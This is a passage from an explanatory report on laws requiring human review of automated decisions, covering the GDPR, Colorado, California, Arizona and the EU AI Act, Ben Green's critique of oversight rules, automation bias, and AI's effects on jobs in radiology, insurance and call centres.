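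The first point is right about causation, but an outsider usually can't tell independent agreement from rubber-stamping, while the employer can keep records that would help. The presumption also determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer has done anything wrong. An employer that fails to rebut it has to provide explanations and a chance of review. The second point seems weaker, because a well-documented human review is the employer's main way of showing that the tool had no material influence.

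An employer could avoid much of the argument by having the manager record a judgement before seeing the score.

#### Review on request

Staney reports that under the adopted rules, an organisation has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review. The rules don't allow AI to assist in the review. This prevents a second model from repeating the first one's mistake, but it rules out tools like the court assistant, which helped people find evidence in long files.

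The right to human review has a large exception, because organisations have to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules specify when a company can refuse. Some limit is understandable, since a review can cost more than the decision is worth. But review is most expensive when there are many decisions or the files are long, which is also when a busy reviewer is more likely to miss something.

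Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation. Enforcement is uncertain for now. According to Staney, the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

### Whether a licensed professional has to decide

For health insurance, several US states require a qualified clinician to make or review the decision to deny care.

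California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues can make that decision. The AI tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

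Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. WISeR has a similar rule for refusals.

These laws give the patient a reviewer who understands the illness and could lose their licence. Regulators can also check a licence easily. But requiring a licence doesn't ensure that a qualified physician reads the case. The Cigna doctors who did the 1.2-second reviews were licensed too.

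Arizona's wording is therefore better than simply requiring a physician's signature. If Ruth's physician accepts the AI's recommendation without opening her file, that is hard to call independent judgement. Texas's wording could go further. If a physician nearly always accepts the AI's recommendation, the AI arguably makes the denial at least "partly", though an insurer would reply that the physician alone makes it.

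All these laws protect patients mainly against wrong denials. That is a reasonable priority for a patient waiting for treatment, but it means the laws don't provide a general check on the AI's accuracy.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems before anyone uses them. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

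Developers must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the people who oversee a system to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

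Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision. Few laws acknowledge that a reviewer with full authority may still follow a system's wrong answer.

But awareness is a weak remedy. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice lowered the scores even of physicians who had AI training. A warning on the screen could satisfy a narrow reading of this provision. A better reading starts from the requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and a warning alone doesn't achieve that if reviewers keep accepting mistakes.

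The Act has a more specific rule for software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The second check reduces the influence of one careless reviewer, but two people looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake.

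Article 14 was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026. During 2026, the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An employer using AI to rank applicants in the EU today therefore has no duty under Article 14, but is already subject to the GDPR.

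Article 26 describes the kind of person who should provide the required oversight, but the Act sets no maximum caseload, minimum time per case or acceptable catch rate. Those would largely determine whether the oversight works. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how companies should provide the oversight or who the person should be, which is a little unfair given Article 26.

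### Which laws require evidence that review catches errors

These laws require evidence about the software, the reviewer or the procedure, but none requires an organisation to measure how many AI errors its reviewers catch.

| Law | Evidence about the AI | Evidence about human review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A risk assessment for many automated decisions | That a person had a real influence, if the organisation says Article 22 doesn't apply |
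| Colorado SB 26-189 and its rules | The developer's account of known limitations | The reviewer's authority, training, time and use of other information |
| California SB 1120 | Periodic review of the tool's performance and outcomes | That a competent licensed professional decided |
| EU AI Act | Testing, and a stated level of accuracy | The developer's assessment of the oversight measures the system needs |

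The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a test of whether human review works. A developer has to assess which oversight measures are necessary, and could do so by planting errors in the AI's decisions and counting how many of them reviewers reject. But the Act doesn't prescribe that test, and a developer's results might not carry over to a customer whose staff have half as much time for review.

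California's SB 1120 could also produce useful evidence, because an insurer that examines its tool's outcomes may discover that physicians have been approving wrong denials. But the insurer can comply without calculating a catch rate. Medical-device regulation has a stronger tradition of testing people and software together, but those studies happen mostly before a device goes on sale, so they can't show how carefully a clinician uses it two years later.

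An organisation can meet every procedural condition and still have ineffective review. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had expertise, could see the images and were free to disagree with the AI, yet they usually gave a wrong answer when it did.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks such rules can do more harm than good. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two controversial American risk-assessment tools, one used in criminal justice and one in child welfare.

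Green found three approaches to human review. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials remain free to depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All three depend on people being able to notice and correct the software's mistakes. Green concludes from the research that people can't do this reliably.

His second argument is that if human oversight doesn't work, a rule that permits an algorithm on condition that someone oversees it makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency can use the system, the supplier can sell it, and when something goes wrong, both can blame the official who was overseeing it.

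In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that made it kept the details of its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and said judges must not treat it as decisive. It therefore allowed the score partly because judges kept their discretion, but it didn't require evidence that they could tell a misleading score from an accurate one.

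Green doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms or banning governments from using them. He proposes two steps before an agency adopts one:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works.
2. The agency publishes this justification, and can use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

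If the evidence is insufficient, the agency can't use the algorithm. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, adding human review doesn't make it acceptable.

Suppose a benefits agency tests its caseworkers' reviews and finds that they add more errors than they correct, as the less accurate physicians did in the earlier insurance example. Under most current laws, the agency could describe its caseworkers' training and authority and use the software anyway. The first step of Green's proposal would require it to redesign the review or give up the software.

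Green's claim about human ability is somewhat too strong. For example, students using the Los Angeles court assistant caught most of its mistakes. People can catch errors when the evidence is visible and quick to check. But this supports his proposal, because whether people can catch errors depends on the task and has to be tested.

A harder problem is that evidence gathered before adoption can go out of date. The testers in Anthropic's experiment became much less vigilant within a single session. A two-week trial with attentive caseworkers could therefore justify a system that they barely check a year later. The agency would have to repeat the test, and the approval would need to lapse if caseworkers began to catch a smaller share of errors.

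If officials make more mistakes alone than with the software, waiting for evidence also leaves some people with wrong decisions. A limited trial with a blind audit would reduce this harm and supply the missing evidence. Green wrote about government, but a private insurer has no voters to approve its software, so a regulator would have to approve it instead.

### Dignity, reasons and accountability

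One answer to Green is that human review was always meant to do more than improve accuracy. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing that described their profile or personality. Article 22 of the GDPR descends partly from that law. The concern was that a computer shouldn't judge a person, and making the computer more accurate doesn't obviously remove that concern.

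The philosophical version of this argument concerns individual justice, the idea that a decision should respond to a person's own circumstances. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to people who miss two appointments, and one claimant missed her second because her son had died that morning. Software that applies the rule perfectly may have no field for her son's death. A caseworker can recognise that the people who wrote the rule didn't have such a case in mind. Green accepts much of this, citing the researcher Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

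On this view, comparing error rates answers only part of the question. To count the caseworker's decision as right or wrong, someone must first decide whether a bereaved mother deserves an exception, and the claimant wants a person to make that judgement.

A second part of the argument is that someone who loses a benefit should be able to learn why, reply to the explanation and get a response. The EU Court of Justice moved in this direction in 2025, when it ruled in a case about an automated credit check that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Software can produce a fluent explanation, but it can't take responsibility for changing the decision when the claimant shows that the explanation is unfair.

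An official who decides a claim can be held accountable for the decision. The claimant can complain about her, a court can question her, and her employer can discipline her, and she knows this when she decides. If the only human involved is an engineer who adjusted a threshold two years ago, it is much harder to identify anyone who chose to stop the claimant's payments.

The strongest objection to requiring a human decision is that more people may receive wrong decisions. Suppose software would wrongly refuse 50 of 1,000 claimants and officials would wrongly refuse 100. Requiring officials to decide would give everyone the respect of a human judge, but 50 more people would lose money they need, and they are unlikely to feel respected. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

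Letting people choose avoids much of this conflict. A claimant who wants a quick answer can accept the software's decision, and one who thinks it has misunderstood her can ask for a person to review it. The GDPR and the UK rules provide something like this for decisions made by software alone, and Colorado law does so where human review is commercially reasonable. This works only if people know about the right and can use it. Most Medicare Advantage denials go unappealed, so a right to ask for review is a poor substitute for checking decisions that could do serious harm.

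The dignity argument doesn't justify rubber-stamping either. An official who signs a refusal without reading the claimant's letter hasn't considered her circumstances, can't honestly give reasons and may have had no real power to decide otherwise. An organisation that defends its review on these grounds should therefore have evidence, other than a catch rate, that reviewers read what people send, answer their objections and sometimes make exceptions.

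If a decision about a prison sentence, or about whether to remove a child from its parents, depends on moral judgement, a person who starts from a risk score may already have given up part of that judgement. Having people decide without the score may be the better protection, though this goes further than oversight laws do.

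## Effects on jobs in regulated sectors

Laws that require human review rarely specify how long a reviewer must spend on each case. That time largely determines how many jobs such a law protects, because checking a decision can take far less time than making one.

### How many posts a review requirement protects

Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 cases a year. Each takes a caseworker 30 minutes, and a full-time caseworker works 1,600 hours a year. The office then buys software that makes the decisions, and its staff only review them.

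| Arrangement | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide every case in 30 minutes | 50,000 | 31 |
| Five-minute review of every case | 8,333 | 5 |
| Full 30-minute review of one case in five | 10,000 | 6 |
| Review of every case at Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds | 33 | 0.02 |

A short review of every case and a full review of one in five both remove about 25 of the 31 posts. A law that requires only a signature would allow one employee to get through the year's reviews in a week. The law would have to require a 30-minute review of every case to keep all 31 posts. The office would then save nothing on caseworkers and have little reason to buy the software unless it made the final decisions more accurate.

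Staffing also affects the quality of review. If two of the five reviewers leave and the office doesn't replace them, the time for each case falls from about five minutes to three, even if nobody tells the remaining reviewers to be less careful. A minimum time per case would therefore protect both the reviewers' jobs and the claimants.

But some useful checks need very few people. The blind audit of 865 cases described earlier takes 144 hours, less than a tenth of one post, so an employer could run an excellent audit and still dismiss most of its caseworkers.

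More cases could make up for the shorter time spent on each, but the office would need about 600,000 cases a year to keep 31 people busy with five-minute reviews. Benefit claims are unlikely to grow that much. In radiology, demand has grown enough to offset at least some of the time saved.

### Radiology

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May there were 7,469 advertised posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

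Human review requirements partly explain why AI has not replaced radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* adds that the FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a physician, and that malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses no physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign its reports could therefore lose payment and insurance cover, which gives it a stronger reason to keep radiologists than a general duty of "meaningful" review would.

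Radiologists would probably have been busy anyway. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the demand to AI tools that made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Reading images is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which it took 36% of radiologists' time.

When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans, without layoffs. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Faster work made scans more useful, so doctors ordered more of them.

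Jobs that involve no review of AI are also hard to fill. The San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026), a commentary in Fortune. Growing demand explains that shortage better than a rule about who signs the report.

A rule that reserves the final read for a physician doesn't ensure that the physician has enough time. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the software company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If the shift lasted ten hours, he had three to four minutes per study.

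### Insurance

Insurers are losing staff. The Jacobson Group's *September 2026* (2026) reports that US employment at insurance carriers and related firms fell by about 75,400 in the year to August, roughly 2.5% of the workforce. The industry's job losses since early 2025 are already larger than its losses in the financial crisis, according to Sellers (2026), in *US insurers have slashed jobs. Should Australia worry?*

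Claims adjusters, who investigate claims and work out what the insurer should pay, are among those affected. They lost 2,500 jobs between October and November 2025, the largest fall of any group in insurance that month, according to PIA West's *Insurance Jobs* (2026).

Some companies have explicitly blamed AI for job cuts. *AI is cutting insurance jobs* (Green, 2026) reports that the broker Acrisure cut 2,250 jobs in May. Allianz plans to cut as many as 1,800 at its travel insurance and assistance business, according to *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (Claims Journal, 2026). Its chief executive gave AI as the cause, according to *Allianz confirms hundreds of job cuts as AI reshapes insurance* (Sellers, 2026).

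These announcements are evidence of what the companies intend, which may differ from what the software can do. Snape (2026), in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*, found it unclear whether the money insurers divert from jobs to technology is bringing the results they expect. A company may also prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI rather than because of weak sales.

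Insurance Business' *US insurance sector sheds 10,700 jobs as automation pressure builds* cites a survey from early 2026 in which only 7% of insurers expected to reduce staff over the next 12 months. Employment can still fall without dismissals if insurers don't replace people who leave. Among property and casualty insurers that cut positions, automation was the most common reason.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of claims adjusters and similar workers will fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035. It still expects about 21,600 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation.

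Laws that require a licensed professional to decide or review health insurance denials protect few jobs in regulated sectors. They create work for the physician who signs a denial, but not for the clerk who used to collect the patient's records or the adjuster who values a damaged car.

### Banking and call centres

Job losses in American banking appear to be much smaller than in insurance. Finance and insurance together lost about 82,000 jobs in the year to August, according to *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* (Sellers, 2026). Subtracting the 75,400 lost in insurance leaves about 7,000 for the rest of finance, including banks. This estimate is rough because the two totals may reflect different revisions, and it could include large cuts in one kind of bank job offset by growth in another.

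The trend is clearer in call centres. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines in the previous 62. The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

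In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work. Since the launch of ChatGPT, it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. The cause therefore seems specific to call centres, and AI is a plausible one. Only 10.8% of call-centre workers in these countries who change jobs move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

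The Philippines has so far avoided this decline. Its contact centres and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). One explanation is that AI helps companies move work to cheaper countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade across borders as language becomes less of a barrier. Jobs could therefore fall worldwide but grow in the Philippines if the country is taking a larger share of the total.

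The table separates what has happened, what employers have announced, and what forecasters expect. The Salesforce figure comes from Outsource Accelerator, and the radiology forecast comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as quoted in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

| Sector | Measured change | Announced cuts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, US | Radiologists up about 10% in ten years | None, though some hospital chiefs want fewer readers | Up 5%, 2024–2034 |
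| Insurance, US | Down about 75,400 in a year | Acrisure, 2,250 | Claims adjusters down 6%, 2025–2035 |
| Insurance, elsewhere | Philippines and other offshore work counted under call centres | Allianz Partners, up to 1,800 | None found for the sector |
| Finance other than insurance, US | Down about 7,000 in a year (rough estimate) | None comparable | None comparable |
| Call centres, worldwide | Down 5.3% from the 2023 peak | Salesforce, 4,000 support jobs | Philippines expects slower growth than it once planned |

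### Separating AI from other causes

The timing of the decline in hiring suggests that AI did not cause all of it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and they think rising interest rates explain it better. The Straits Times reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship in June between AI use and changes in US employment.

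Proof that AI affects jobs would not show how review requirements affect them. Radiology has strict sign-off rules and growing employment, while most call-centre work has no such rules and is shrinking, but the two also differ in training, pay and demand. A fairer test would compare similar staff in neighbouring states before and after one state introduces a requirement. Arizona's rule that a medical director must individually review health insurance denials took effect in July 2026, so researchers could compare clinical staffing at insurers in Arizona and in states without such a rule.

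### Reversals and new work

Some employers have cut jobs too early. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because an AI voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, and the next month the bank decided to keep the jobs and apologised. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, after its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had lowered quality.

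*Where will call center workers go* attributes such reversals to technology that wasn't ready and to customers' preference for dealing with people. If so, the reversals may only postpone the job cuts. Neither company was responding to a law that required human review.

Review can also create work. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its findings are false. In the MASAI trial, however, radiologists who used the software had much less reading to do.

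Medicare's WISeR pilot created work for the clinicians who review refusals and for the doctors' offices that prepare the requests. Patients benefit from this work only if the reviews prevent more harm than the delays cause.

### Where the next reviewers will come from

Reviewers usually learn to recognise bad decisions by making many decisions unaided. Employers who automate the simpler cases may therefore remove the work through which people learn to review the harder ones.

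Insurers seem to want experienced claims adjusters while offering fewer people the chance to gain that experience. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* reports that advertisements for junior adjusters have fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, compared with a 15% fall for entry-level jobs overall. Advertisements for senior adjusters remain about 80% above their 2017 level.

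The same may be happening more widely. An August study from Stanford, which The Straits Times summarises, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, largely because of weaker hiring. The study describes this as an early indication and doesn't claim that AI caused it.

Cutting junior posts can be sensible for a single insurer. Training a new adjuster costs money, the adjuster may then leave for a competitor, and the insurer can fill its six reviewing posts with people who trained years ago. But if most insurers do this, they will run short of trained reviewers as experienced staff retire. A law that requires a "competent" reviewer doesn't oblige anyone to train one. The Straits Times proposes paid apprenticeships and supervised progression into harder work.

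Radiology has a better safeguard, because nobody can become a radiologist without a residency. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) counts 1,241 diagnostic radiology training posts in 2026, 31 more than in 2025. Applicants filled 97.6% of them, down from 98.4% the year before.

Radiology trainees also need to practise without AI. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. A hospital could have trainees record their own reading before seeing the AI's. This would take longer, but it would show supervisors what trainees can do unaided.

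### Whether experienced people lose skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced such software.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before, compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

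The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods; for example, patients may have been healthier. Harvey (2025) notes in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* that the number of procedures had risen and that some experts suspect fatigue.

Another reason for caution is Harvey's report that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the AI switched on, which is still less than they had found earlier without it. In randomised trials, this kind of software has raised detection, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. A change in patients or working conditions would also account for at least part of the fall in unaided detection.

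A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

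| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

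Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of skill might therefore disappear once people stop using AI.

That would be reassuring for a hospital whose software breaks down for a month, but it is less so for human review, because a reviewer needs the skill while using the AI every day. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the software's mistakes, which is what a reviewer has to do. An employer could measure this by regularly giving reviewers some cases without the AI and others with planted errors.

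### The dispute over reserved human roles

In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if the regulations allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system* reports that he suggested having AI read breast scans first and radiologists check only those it found abnormal. He expected major savings and better access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a potential "game-changer".

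Doctors Council (2026), the union for physicians in Katz's hospitals, replied that it welcomes technology that strengthens physicians' judgement but not technology that replaces it. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient deaths. Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

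Radiologists, like hospital executives, have a financial interest in the answer they give, but they also have evidence. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI because there was no good way to ensure that it would work across different hospitals (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). Mousa finds that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Of the models that reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

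Katz's plan also has the routing problem described earlier, because radiologists would see the scans the AI flagged but never the cancers it missed. David Lubarsky, another hospital chief on the same panel, said that a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about three times in 10,000 for women who aren't at high risk. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that he later stressed he meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans.

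Such a figure is less impressive than it sounds because cancer is rare in this group. If 30 of every 10,000 such women had cancer, software that cleared everyone would be right 99.7% of the time. Software that missed three of the 30 cancers would be far better, but a hospital would still need to compare its results with those of radiologists and follow up the women it cleared.

The economic case against reserved roles is that review costs money and makes patients wait. For a radiologist paid $571,000 for 1,600 hours of work, five minutes costs about $30. Checking 100,000 scans at five minutes each would cost about $3 million. If the AI were wrong on 1% of them and radiologists corrected 40% of its errors without adding any, each correction would cost about $7,400. That is worth paying to find a treatable cancer, but not to correct a trivial measurement. The figure also doesn't account for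 patients who wait longer because radiologists are busy with scans that didn't need them.

A more radical view is that AI should act alone wherever reviewers add more errors than they remove. The trial in which GPT-4 alone did better than physicians using it gives this view some support, although it used only six written cases. Where a fair test shows that review makes decisions worse, keeping it to preserve jobs would harm patients. The employer could instead move the reviewers to audits, appeals or cases the software handles badly.

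IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye damage, is one of the few imaging tools the FDA has cleared to work without a physician reading the image. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease and 90.7% of those without it.

Several safeguards replace the reviewer. Mousa explains that the software accepts only adults not previously diagnosed with the disease, and that it must reject poor images and refer those patients to an eye specialist. The maker also compensates clinics that have followed the instructions for damages from the software's mistakes. Ruth's insurer could hardly offer the same assurance for software that doesn't detect when it has failed to read a letter.
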